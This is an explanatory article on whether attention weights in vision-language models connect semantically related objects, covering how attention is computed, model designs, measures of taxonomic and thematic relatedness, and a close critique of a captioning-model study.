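# Does attention in vision-language models link related objects, and what would that explain?

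## How attention connects objects in an image

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and usually produce text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. Most are transformers, neural networks that turn their input into a list of vectors and pass information between them through an operation called attention. Attention computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair of vectors. When two vectors represent two objects in an image, the weight appears to measure how closely the model connects them, and researchers have asked whether objects with high weights between them are also related in meaning.

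Ilinykh and Dobnik (2021), in *What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See*, examined a transformer that writes image captions. In one picture, of a white cow, an object detector had drawn labelled boxes around the things it found. In the model's first layer, the boxes "long tail", "white head" and "white leg" all gave high attention weights to the box "white cow". The model related the tail to the cow in the limited sense that the tail's vector took in a good deal of information from the cow's vector. This doesn't show that the model represents the tail as belonging to the cow, especially since the two boxes overlap and so share some pixels. If the caption mentions a cow, the tail's attention to the cow may or may not have contributed.

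### From scores to weights to output

Every vector in a transformer sits at a position. A position in a text holds a word or a piece of one, and a position in an image holds some part of the picture. The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position *i* should take from position *j*, it computes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, a number that grows as the two vectors align. It divides this score by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vectors, because long vectors would otherwise produce very large scores. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that the weights leaving any one position add up to 1. The output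 at position *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here is the calculation for a picture with three objects, using invented numbers and *d* = 4. The tail's query is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Object | Key | Dot product with the tail's query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
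|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | (4, 0) |
| Cow | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | (1, 3) |
| Tree | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, −2) |

The output at the tail's position is 0.11 × (4, 0) + 0.84 × (1, 3) + 0.04 × (0, −2), or about (1.30, 2.45). Most of it comes from the cow, which has a weight of 0.84. Ilinykh and Dobnik call this an attention link, meaning the weight that one head in one layer places from one object to another.

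The link can be stronger in one direction than the other. The tail's weight to the cow is 0.84, but if the cow's query is (0, 0, 2, 0), the same keys give a weight of only 0.42 from the cow back to the tail. The weight also depends on what else is in the picture. If a second cow with an identical key is added, the tail's weight to the first cow drops to 0.46, although neither the tail nor that cow has changed. Finally, the weight doesn't measure the size of the value it multiplies. If the cow's value shrinks to (0.1, 0.3), the weight stays at 0.84, but the output falls to about (0.54, 0.17), and the tail's own value now contributes more than the cow's.

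A transformer runs this computation many times. Each attention head has its own query, key and value matrices, so two heads can weight the same pair of objects differently. Vaswani and colleagues used eight parallel heads in every layer, joined their outputs end to end, and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their result to the position's existing vector, and the next layer starts from the updated vectors. The captioning model has six layers of eight heads, which makes 48 weights from the tail to the cow and 48 from the cow to the tail. Anyone who says "the model attends from tail to cow" therefore has to specify which of the 48 tail-to-cow weights they mean, or how they averaged them.

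Attention links are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. By the sixth layer, five rounds of mixing have added information from the tail, the trees and the building to the vector at the cow's position, so a link to "white cow" is a link to a vector that no longer represents only the cow.

### Image to image, word to image, word to word

An attention weight can connect two image positions, a word and an image position, or two words. The phrase "attention in vision-language models" is used for studies of all three, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

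Attention is between objects in the picture only when it goes from one image position to another. The weight from "long tail" to "white cow" is an example.

Attention from a word to an image position shows which parts of the picture feed into the model's text. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, measured it in nine models of the LLaVA family. They asked counting questions whose answer was a single digit and recorded, for every head and layer, how much weight the answer position gave to the image as a whole. For models with a fixed grid of 576 image positions, they also recorded the weight on the positions inside a box that the question pointed to. Such a map can show that a cow and its tail both received high weight when the model wrote "cow", but not that either one attended to the other, because information from each might reach the word separately.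 The same limit applies to phrase grounding, the task of matching a phrase to a box. Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019), in *VisualBERT*, trained a model to do this through attention and took the box with the most weight from the phrase's last word piece as its answer. This is good evidence about how words relate to boxes, but it doesn't measure attention between boxes.

Attention from word to word stays inside the text. If the caption contains "cow" and "tail", a head can link the two words because they often appear together in English, whatever the picture shows.

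### Regions and patches

The content of an image position depends on how the model receives the picture. In the older method, an object detector proposes boxes, called regions, and a vector summarises the contents of each. The captioning model that Ilinykh and Dobnik studied gets 36 regions per image, each described by 2,048 numbers. Attention between two objects in a given head is then one number in each direction, and the detector's labels identify the objects. But several boxes can cover the same object or its parts. In a picture of a cat, Ilinykh and Dobnik found separate boxes for the cat, its leg and the paw on the leg, and more than one box for a single banana peel.

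The newer method cuts the picture into a fixed grid of squares, called patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that a plain transformer can classify images from patches alone. An image of height H and width W, cut into squares of side P, gives HW/P² patches, so a picture of 336 by 336 pixels with 14-pixel patches has 24 × 24 = 576. The patches have no labels, and few coincide with an object. A cow might cover 60 patches and its tail 4, each of which also contains some grass.

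"The attention from tail to cow" is then 240 numbers per head, and someone has to decide how to combine them. This takes a mask for each object, meaning a list of the patches it covers, and a rule for averaging. One natural rule adds up the weight that each patch of object A places on all of object B, then averages over the patches of A:

$$\alpha(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}\alpha_{ij}$$

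The rule favours large targets. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 576 patches would score 0.10 from tail to cow and 0.007 from cow to tail, whatever the two objects were. Dividing by the number of patches in B as well removes that effect, but it gives a low score to attention focused on a small part of a large object. A tail patch that puts 0.9 of its weight on a single patch of the cow would score 0.015. So a figure for attention between objects in a patch-based model is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to calculate it, and it isn't directly comparable with a weight between two regions.

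### Separate streams

Research on this question often examines three model designs, which differ in where image positions can attend to one another and whether text can alter the result.

The captioning model in *Image Captioning* (Herdade, Kappeler and colleagues, 2019) keeps image and text apart for most of the computation. Its encoder receives only image regions, so all of its attention is between regions. A decoder then writes the caption word by word, attending to the words so far and to the encoder's output. Because no words enter the encoder, the link from tail to cow is the same whatever caption follows, and language can shape that link only through training.

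This encoder also departs from the standard formula by multiplying the exponential of each score, before normalising, by a learned factor that depends on the two boxes' relative position and size. In the worked example, a factor of 0.1 for the cow's box and 1 for the others would cut the tail's link to the cow from 0.84 to 0.35. Herdade and colleagues show a beach scene in which one chair attends strongly to its companion chair, the beach and the umbrella above, all of which appear in the caption. Because the strength of every such link depends partly on geometry, it can't be attributed to the content of the boxes alone.

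LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019) also begins with separate streams, with nine layers for the words and five for 36 image regions. It then adds five joint layers. In each of these, words attend to regions and regions to words, and then the regions attend to one another again. The sentence can therefore change the links between objects in the five joint layers, but not in the five region layers before them.

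### A single stream

UNITER (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) puts image regions and words into one sequence and runs one transformer over all of it. VisualBERT does the same. In both models, any region can attend to any other region and to any word, in every layer.

The weights leaving a region must still add up to 1, but here some of that weight goes to the words. A region that gives 0.6 of its attention to the sentence has 0.4 left for all the boxes, so its links to other objects will look weak even if most of that 0.4 goes to one of them. The size of this effect varies by head. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) checked all 144 heads of the smaller UNITER model for cases where at least one region placed more than half its weight on the text. This happened in more than half of the image-caption pairs for 15% of the heads, and in 92% of the pairs for the most extreme head,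 while in some heads it never happened. Averaging region-to-region weights over all heads of such a model mixes heads that mostly connect objects with heads that mostly attend to the caption.

### A vision encoder feeding a language model

Most recent open models follow the design of LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced. A vision transformer processes the image patches, a small connecting network converts its output into vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors, and the language model receives these in one sequence with the text. Image positions can attend to each other in both the vision encoder and the language model, but under different rules.

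In a standard vision encoder, every patch can attend to every other, but some encoders restrict this to save computation. Qwen2.5-VL, a widely studied model from Alibaba, has 32 encoder layers, and according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), only four use full attention. In the other 28, a patch can attend only within a window of 112 pixels, or 8 by 8 patches, so those layers can't directly link two objects on opposite sides of a picture, however closely related they are.

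The language model normally applies a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to anything later in the sequence. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) writes the mask as a matrix added to the scores before the softmax, with 0 where *j* ≤ *i* and −∞ everywhere else. Since the exponential of −∞ is 0, the masked positions get zero weight. The mask makes sense for text because a model that predicts the next word mustn't have access to it. Image patches have no such order, but they enter the sequence row by row from the top left, so the mask stops them from attending to later patches too. If a street scene has a traffic light near the top and a motorcycle near the bottom, the motorcycle's patches can attend to the traffic light, but not the other way round. The zero weight in that direction reflects only the layout of the photograph. Patches also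 can't attend to text that follows the image, so when the question comes after the picture, the links between objects are the same for every question.

Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, measured what the mask costs. They trained LLaVA-type models with and without it among image positions, and used a simple classifier to read each patch's category from its vector inside the language model. Without the mask, accuracy on the very first patch, which otherwise has no other patch to attend to, rose by 14.35 percentage points. The gain shrank quickly for later patches. (PaliGemma, a Google model, goes further and lifts the mask for the image and the prompt together, so there the question can influence how image positions attend to each other.)

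In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA models in which image positions received no attention updates inside the language model, although words could still attend to them. Average scores on vision-centred tests fell from 39.3 to 24.9 with a language model of 3 billion parameters, and from 45.0 to 40.8 with one of 7 billion. So the updates matter, at least in the smaller model, even though the vision encoder has already processed the image. This does not show that they relate different objects. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention to patches that the classifier had correctly labelled "ceiling", neighbouring ceiling patches that it had mistaken for sky took longer to recover, so the useful attention in that case ran between parts of the same ceiling.

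Newer Qwen models complicate the measurement further. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into a single position in the language model, so a thin tail may share its position with the grass behind it. Features from three levels of the encoder also enter the first three layers of the language model directly, where they are combined with whatever attention has gathered. In Qwen3.5, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the language model has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Linear attention takes less compute and doesn't use a softmax, so only eight layers of the 32-layer version have attention weights of the kind in the formula above.

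## What counts as related, and how it is scored

Testing whether attention links related objects requires an attention weight and a relatedness score for each pair of objects. The relatedness score must come from a source other than the model's attention, usually text, a hand-made database or people. These sources can disagree about the same pair because there are different kinds of relation. A cow is related to a horse in one way, to its own tail in another, and to the fence around its field in a third.

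### Kinds, scenes and parts

Psychologists call two things taxonomically related if they belong to the same category and share features, as a dog and a wolf do. Two things are thematically related if they play complementary roles in the same scene or event, as a dog and a leash do. *The Emotional Facet of Subjective and Neural Indices of Similarity* cites a definition from Estes, Golonka and Jones (2011) under which the connection can be temporal, spatial, causal or functional, so milk and jam qualify because of their roles at breakfast. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira (2025), in *The Tug of War between Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Young Toddlers*, give a table, after Mirman, Landrigan and Britt (2017), in which each column is a category and each row is a theme:

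| Animal | Food | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bone | Leash |
| Horse | Apple | Saddle |
| Mouse | Cheese | Trap |

The distinction also shows up in the mistakes people make after brain damage. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira describe a study of 86 patients with aphasia, who made 779 errors when naming pictures. Most were taxonomic, such as "grape" for an apple, and a small minority were thematic, such as "worm" for an apple. The researchers who ran the study traced the two kinds of error to damage in different brain regions.

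A pair can have both a taxonomic and a thematic relation. *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* (Jones and Golonka, 2012) gives the example of ice cream and cake, which are two desserts that also go together at a party.

Thematic relatedness is narrower than co-occurrence. Kacmajor, Klubička and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings*, use "non-taxonomic" for any two concepts that are related because they occur in the same contexts, and reserve "thematic" for those that also play complementary roles, such as a doctor and a nurse in surgery. A cow and a tree may often appear in the same photograph without either having a role that involves the other. Some words go together only because of a set phrase. For example, Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira list "cottage" and "cheese" as associated but neither taxonomically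 nor thematically related.

A tail is part of a cow, so it fits neither category well. It isn't the same kind of thing as a cow, or a separate participant in a scene with one. In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) distinguish six relations that English speakers express with "part of": component and object (pedal and bike), member and collection (ship and fleet), portion and mass (slice and pie), stuff and object (steel and car), feature and activity (paying and shopping), and place and area (the Everglades and Florida). Tail and cow are a component and an object, while cow and herd are a member and a collection. Class membership is not one of the six, because a cow is an animal rather than part of one.

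Winston and colleagues also distinguish parts from pieces. Sawing up a typewriter produces pieces with arbitrary boundaries, whereas a key is a component with a function. By this standard, an image patch that shows half a tail and some grass contains at most a piece of the cow. They also distinguish being part of something from merely being inside it (spatial inclusion). This matters for object detectors because a box drawn around a cow may contain a smaller box around a fence post, which is not part of the cow.

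The distinction between part-whole and thematic relations is less clear. Winston and colleagues count a refrigerator as an optional part of a kitchen, but Jones and Golonka treat object-location pairs such as hay and barn as thematic.

### The available yardsticks

The most direct measure of taxonomic relatedness is distance in a hand-made hierarchy. WordNet, a database of English words, places "dog" under "canine", which sits under broader categories up to "animal" and beyond. Two words score high if they share a specific category and low if they share only categories near the top. WordNet also records which things are parts of others, but through separate links that this kind of score doesn't use.

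Word embeddings are vectors learned from text, and researchers usually compare two of them by their cosine:

$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, gives similar vectors to words that have similar neighbours in text. "Cow" and "horse" end up close because both come before words like "grazed". Words that merely appear together can also end up close. If the five words on either side count as neighbours, then in the sentence "The cow by the fence swished its tail", "cow" and "tail" share the neighbours "by", "the", "fence", "swished" and "its", which pushes their vectors together. If only one word on either side counts, "cow" has the neighbours "the" and "by" and "tail" has only "its", so they share none.

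The number of neighbouring words, called the window, therefore affects which relations the cosine reflects. *Fuzzy paraphrases in learning word representations with a lexicon* (2016) found that larger windows favour relatedness over similarity. The effect can also depend on which of the two versions of word2vec is used. The first predicts a word from its neighbours, and the second predicts the neighbours from the word. *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models* (2019) found that a larger window typically improved the first version's match with human ratings but made little difference to the second's. Ready-made vectors, such as those Ilinykh and Dobnik downloaded for the captioning study, come with these choices already made.

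How badly do cosines mix the relations? Jones and Golonka compared 78 thematic and 85 taxonomic word pairs using latent semantic analysis, an older way of deriving word vectors from texts. The average cosine was 0.33 for the thematic pairs and 0.38 for the taxonomic ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, checked several measures against 659 word pairs that people had rated for both relations. The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

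| Measure | Taxonomic similarity | Thematic relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet distance | 0.620 | −0.374 |
| Cosine, BERT vectors | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| Cosine, OpenAI vectors | 0.347 | 0.182 |
| Xiao and colleagues' trained scorer | 0.667 | 0.506 |

WordNet is a good measure of taxonomic relations but a misleading one for thematic relations. The BERT cosine is weakly correlated with both, so a high value does little to show which relation a pair has. Word2vec is not among these measures, but Kacmajor and colleagues report that models based on co-occurrence statistics, including word2vec, did badly on taxonomic datasets, while WordNet-style measures did badly on thematic ones. Xiao and colleagues trained the small network in the last row on 71,346 pairs scored by three language models. It gives each pair two separate scores, which seems to suit the question about attention better than any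 single number.

Some studies then cluster the embeddings and treat two words as related if they fall in the same cluster. This replaces a graded similarity with a yes-or-no label, which depends on the number of clusters and on which other words are in the set.

Co-occurrence counts skip the vectors. A raw count favours common things, so researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often *x* and *y* appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

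$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that two objects appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles that frequency relative to chance. PMI picks up thematic pairs, parts, set phrases and shared backgrounds, but doesn't distinguish between them. It also overrates rare pairs. Two objects that each appear in only one of 1,000 photographs, and happen to share that photograph, get a PMI of about 10.

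Human ratings depend heavily on the instructions. WordSim-353, an older set of word pairs, has ratings of association in general. *SimLex-999* (2014) asked people to rate only similarity, and "student" and "pupil" scored 9.40 out of 10. The paper also had 100 new participants rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions. The average rating fell, largely because pairs that were associated but dissimilar scored lower. This suggests people can separate similarity from association when told to, but without such instructions they tend to judge thematically related things to be more similar than unrelated ones.

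Finally, relatedness can be scored using Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the objects and written down relations between them, such as a cow that *has* a tail or *stands behind* a fence. This is the only one of these measures that applies to the particular cow in the picture. But many of the relations are purely spatial, two horses at opposite ends of a field may have none, and a missing relation may just mean that nobody wrote it down.

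### One cow, several verdicts

Suppose 1,000 photographs of the countryside include 50 with a cow, 40 with a horse, 100 with a visible tail, 400 with a tree and 100 with a fence. A cow appears with a horse in 1 photograph, a tail in 40, a tree in 20 and a fence in 20. By raw count, trees and fences are equally related to cows. PMI instead compares each count with the number expected by chance, which is 50 × 400/1,000 = 20 for a cow and a tree but only 50 × 100/1,000 = 5 for a cow and a fence. The PMI is therefore log₂(20/20) = 0 for the tree and log₂(20/5) = 2 for the fence.

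Suppose also that an embedding method, reduced to two dimensions, places "cow" at (5, 4), "horse" at (5, 5), "tail" at (5, 1), "tree" at (1, 5) and "fence" at (1, 4). The k-means algorithm searches for the *k* clusters that minimise the total squared distance between each word and the centre of its cluster. With two clusters, the best grouping puts "cow", "horse" and "tail" in one and "tree" and "fence" in the other. With three, "tail" is in a cluster by itself.

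The WordNet categories are real, but the counts and positions are invented, and so is a photograph for which the annotators recorded that the cow has a tail and stands behind a fence.

| Pair | Nearest shared WordNet category | PMI | Same cluster, *k* = 2 | Same cluster, *k* = 3 | Annotated relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, horse | Ungulate | −1 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cow, tail | Physical entity | 3 | Yes | No | Has |
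| Cow, tree | Organism | 0 | No | No | None |
| Cow, fence | Whole | 2 | No | No | Behind |

Cow and horse are the most related pair according to WordNet and the least related according to PMI. Cow and tail are the most related pair according to PMI and the least related according to WordNet, which places cows closer to trees than to tails because cows and trees are both organisms and a tail is a body part. Cow and tail also go from related to unrelated when the number of clusters changes from two to three. A head that always linked cows to their tails would therefore look highly sensitive to meaning under some of these measures and insensitive to it under others, even though its attention weights were the same.

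PMI also depends on whether co-occurrences are counted in images or in text. Cows and horses may rarely appear in the same photograph but often appear in the same sentence about farms, so their PMI could be negative in images and positive in text.

### What "thematic" means in the captioning study

*What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See* defines two objects as "thematically related" if their labels fall in the same word2vec cluster. Ilinykh and Dobnik removed adjectives from the detector's labels, so that "grey cat" and "grey table" wouldn't count as related because of their colour, and then sorted the labels into three clusters.

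Psychologists use the word differently. In the toy example, the cluster of cow, horse and tail contains a taxonomic pair and two part-whole pairs, while the tree and fence in the other cluster merely share a setting. Real word2vec clusters are likely to be similarly mixed, since the vectors put words close together for all of these reasons. The study's examples of thematic links in the first layer, such as the white cow's tail and a motorcycle's tires, join parts to their wholes.

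Meanwhile, some links that psychologists would call thematic may have counted as unrelated. In the last layer, the model linked "red motorcycle" to "green traffic light". These are different kinds of thing with complementary roles in traffic, since the light tells the rider when to stop. If their labels fell into different clusters, the score counted this link as evidence against thematic relatedness. (One could object that the motorcycle in this picture is parked, so the light has no role in what it is doing and the two only share a street. The same layer also linked the motorcycle to a "metal door", which is even harder to describe as thematic.)

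A clearer name for the study's measure is the same-cluster share, the proportion of a head's attention links that join objects whose labels fall in the same cluster. Ilinykh and Dobnik found that this share falls in deeper layers, but thematic links in the psychologists' sense might be getting either rarer or more common there.

### What image representations encode

All of these scores except the annotated relations describe words or concepts in general. They don't measure whether a vision model's own vectors for related objects are close together. If those vectors aren't close, a head in the first layer has little information to use beyond appearance and position.

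Lee, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?*, tested 20 pretrained models on image triplets, each with a query object, a related object and an unrelated object that resembles the query in colour or shape. A model passes a triplet if the query's cosine with the related object is higher than its cosine with the unrelated one, so guessing would score 50%. Their first test set, POPORO, has 400 triplets from a 2012 psychology study in which 132 people rated how related the objects were. The relation is taxonomic in 215 triplets and thematic in 185.

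Every model did better on the taxonomic targets than on the thematic ones. The best overall was a version of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, which many VLMs use as their vision encoder. It chose correctly in 92.09% of the taxonomic triplets and 78.92% of the thematic ones. DINOv1 ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images without text or labels, had the largest gap, with 61.86% and 37.30%. Its thematic score is well below chance, which makes sense if the model mostly compares appearances, because a leash doesn't look like a dog and the distractor was chosen to resemble the query.

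Training with captions seems to help with both taxonomic and thematic relations. Lee and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy at recognising objects, one trained as CLIP and the other on images alone. CLIP scored 74.88% on taxonomic targets and 56.22% on thematic ones, while the image-only model scored 49.30% and 37.30%. CLIP also had far more training data, so the captions may not account for the whole difference.

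The detector that supplied the captioning model's regions is built on ResNet-101, an older kind of network. A ResNet-101 trained only to classify photographs scored 48.84% and 47.03% in this test, about what guessing would give. The detector was also trained on Visual Genome's object labels, so its vectors may do better, but it would be unwise to assume that they encode much relatedness beyond similar appearance.

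Results differed on Lee and colleagues' second test set, PoporoIN, which has 1,000 triplets of ordinary photographs, half taxonomic and half thematic. Two language models proposed the pairs, and Lee and colleagues removed bad ones. Four of the seven CLIP models did better on thematic targets than on taxonomic ones. The model that had scored 92.09% and 78.92% on POPORO scored 67.80% and 77.20% on PoporoIN.

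The authors suspect that the language models proposed thematic pairs that are conventional in text, such as a corkscrew and a wine bottle, and that these are easy for a model trained on captions. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because most of the reversal in the four models that reversed came from taxonomic pairs getting harder. Taxonomic accuracy dropped by 13 to 24 percentage points between the two test sets, while thematic accuracy rose by 4 to 13 points in three of those models and fell slightly in the fourth. One model trained without captions also reversed, but by only 1.6 points, or 8 triplets out of 500. The order of the two relations in CLIP models evidently depends on who chose the pairs and the photographs.

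The test has no separate category for parts. Lee and colleagues give a bathtub and a faucet as an example of a thematic pair, though many people would call the faucet part of the bathtub. The two objects are always in separate images, so there is no attention between them, and the results are about how models represent objects.

### What training on images adds to a language model

A VLM built on a language model also inherits what that model learned from text about categories. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used seven pairs of models to examine what image training adds. Each pair consisted of a VLM and the text-only model its developers built it from.

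In one study, annotated scenes were turned into written descriptions, and questions about them replaced an object's name with a broader category. If the description mentioned a dog, for example, the question might be whether there were any mammals. No images were involved, but the VLM did better than the other model in six of the seven pairs.

Qin and colleagues found little sign that image training had changed what the models knew about categories, which is one possible explanation for this result. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Their output vectors also arranged concepts in nearly the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95.

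The models differed when they had to use this knowledge. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the one studied most closely, the VLM's internal representations separated questions with a correct broader category from those with a wrong one more cleanly than the text-only model's did. The similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question also better predicted whether the VLM would answer correctly.

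Visual similarity may be part of the reason. The same VLM did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines, and this pattern was much weaker in its text-only counterpart. The analysis is correlational and covers only taxonomic relations. Image training might improve thematic and part-whole knowledge more, since a photograph can show a saddle on a horse or a tail on a cow, but Qin and colleagues didn't test either.

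## A captioning model's links between objects, layer by layer

The most direct test of whether attention links related objects is Ilinykh and Dobnik's *What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See*, which scores every attention head in the image encoder of one captioning model. Herdade and colleagues built the model, which has six layers of eight heads and uses 36 detected regions per image. Ilinykh and Dobnik downloaded the trained version and left it unchanged for most of their experiments.

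Herdade and colleagues trained the model on 113,000 photographs of everyday scenes from MSCOCO, each with five human captions. For the first 30 passes over the images, the model learned to predict the next word of a human caption. For the next 30, it wrote whole captions, and reinforcement learning favoured those that scored well on CIDEr-D, a measure of how closely a caption agrees with the human ones.

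Ilinykh and Dobnik tested the model on 5,000 other MSCOCO images. They fed it the human captions word by word, replacing each word it predicted with the one the person had written, to get the attention that goes with natural descriptions. No words enter the encoder, so this doesn't affect the links between objects, which are the same for all five captions of an image.

The treatment of geometry matters more. The encoder multiplies in a learned geometric factor before it normalises its weights. By the article's description, Ilinykh and Dobnik applied the softmax to the scores without this factor, so their links are not quite the weights that the model uses. In the earlier example, where geometry cut the tail's link to the cow from 0.84 to 0.35, they would have recorded 0.84. If the factor is zero, the model takes no information from an object, even if they recorded a strong link to it. Leaving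 out the factor does make the first layer's links easier to interpret, because they depend only on the regions' own vectors. From the second layer on, the vectors already contain information that geometry helped to select.

### Computing the same-cluster share

The detector gives each region a label, such as "cow", and often an attribute, such as "white". It chooses from 1,600 labels and 400 attributes, according to Ilinykh's doctoral thesis, *Computational Models of Language and Vision* (2024). Ilinykh and Dobnik removed the attributes, looked up each label's vector in word2vec trained on Google News, and used k-means to sort the vectors into three clusters. They count two regions as "thematically related", in a loose sense, if their labels are in the same cluster.

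They chose three clusters because the noun phrases in a caption describe three objects on average. That average doesn't show that the labels form three natural groups. A caption about a man, a woman and a dog mentions three objects, but word2vec might place all three close together. Their reason for choosing three and the article's mention of clusters "for a specific image" both suggest that they clustered each image's labels separately. If so, the same two labels can be related in one photograph and unrelated in another. "Cow" and "tree" might be in different clusters in a picture of a farm, but share a cluster in a street scene where most of the other labels are parts of vehicles.

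The last step is to compute, for each head, how much of its attention stays within clusters:

$$\text{share}(\ell,h)=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i=c_j]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{ij}}$$

Here ℓ is the layer and *h* the head. *I* is the set of test images, |*I*| is their number (5,000), and *x* is one of them. *N* is the number of regions in an image (36), and α*ᵢⱼ* is the weight that head *h* in layer ℓ places from region *i* to region *j* of image *x*. The cluster of region *i*'s label is *cᵢ*, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the two clusters are the same and 0 if they differ. Since the weights leaving a region add up to 1, the denominator is always 36. (The article prints the sum over images inside the fraction and still divides by the number of images. Taken literally, this would make every share 5,000 times too small,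 but the reported percentages fit the version above.)

Take the tail, cow and tree from the first worked example, with invented weights for the tree, and suppose that "tail" and "cow" share a cluster:

| From | To tail | To cow | To tree | Weight within the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Cow | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Tree | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

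The last column adds up to 2.04, so the share is 2.04/3, or 68%. If k-means had put "tail" in a cluster by itself, the same weights would give 26%, all of it from objects attending to themselves. The formula includes this self-attention because *i* and *j* can be the same region, and a region always shares a cluster with itself. A head in which every object attended only to itself would therefore score 100% without linking any two objects.

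The share also measures the weight of links rather than their number, so one link of 0.9 counts as much as nine links of 0.1. When the article reports that links join objects of the same cluster "in 50% of cases", the 50% is a share of weight.

### Results by head and layer

The same-cluster share averages 50% in the first layer and 41% in the last. Head 4 of layer 1 has the highest share, 62%, and head 2 of layer 6 has the lowest, 33%. Ilinykh and Dobnik conclude that the model captures relations between thematically related objects mainly in its first layers.

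The decline is uneven, however. In descending order, the five heads with the highest shares are head 4 of layer 1, head 7 of layer 3, heads 1 and 2 of layer 1, and head 1 of layer 3. (The article's text places four of them in the first layer, but its list has three.) None is in layer 2. The 29-point gap between the best and worst heads is about three times the gap between the first and last layers, so a head's layer is a poor guide to its share.

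Even in the first layer, half of the attention goes to objects in other clusters. The article doesn't report what this share would be if a head spread its attention evenly, so we can't tell whether half is high.

In the photographs of the cow and the motorcycle, the first-layer links already described run from parts to wholes. In the last layer, heads link the cow to "tall trees", "green tree" and "yellow building", and the motorcycle to a walking man, the metal door and the traffic light. Ilinykh and Dobnik infer that early layers learn local relations, such as those between parts and wholes, and that deeper layers relate separate objects across the scene.

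This reasonably describes the two pictures, although each diagram shows only some of the 36 regions. The same-cluster share can't confirm the description for the other 4,998 images because it doesn't distinguish parts from other members of a cluster. A fall from 50% to 41% could mean fewer links between tails and cows, fewer between cows and other cows, or objects attending less to themselves.

### Narrower attention in deeper layers

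The study also measures how widely each head spreads its attention. It uses entropy, which for the weights leaving region *i* is

$$E_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

Dividing by log *N*, the largest possible value, puts the result between 0 and 1. A region that attends equally to all 36 regions has a normalised entropy of 1, one that attends equally to two has 0.19, and one that attends to a single region has 0. (The article's formula adds up the weights arriving at a region instead. Those needn't sum to 1, so log *N* would not be their maximum, and the version above is probably the one intended.)

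Entropy is highest in the first layer and falls gradually with depth, though heads in the same layer differ. The remaining links also become stronger. Low entropy means only that one score is much higher than the rest, although Ilinykh and Dobnik describe these changes as growing confidence about which objects to relate. In the motorcycle picture, a head in the third layer links every displayed object to the motorcycle. Such a head can have near-zero entropy without its attention distinguishing objects related to the motorcycle from unrelated ones.

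To find out where the change happens, Ilinykh and Dobnik compared neighbouring layers. For each region, they took its 36 outgoing attention weights in one layer and in the next, computed the cosine between the two lists, and averaged over regions, heads and images. The first three layers had very different attention patterns. Layers 4, 5 and 6 were more alike, with a cosine almost 0.25 higher, though still below 0.9. They therefore suggest that their findings about the last layer may also hold for layers 4 and 5, and that the change happens around the middle of the encoder.

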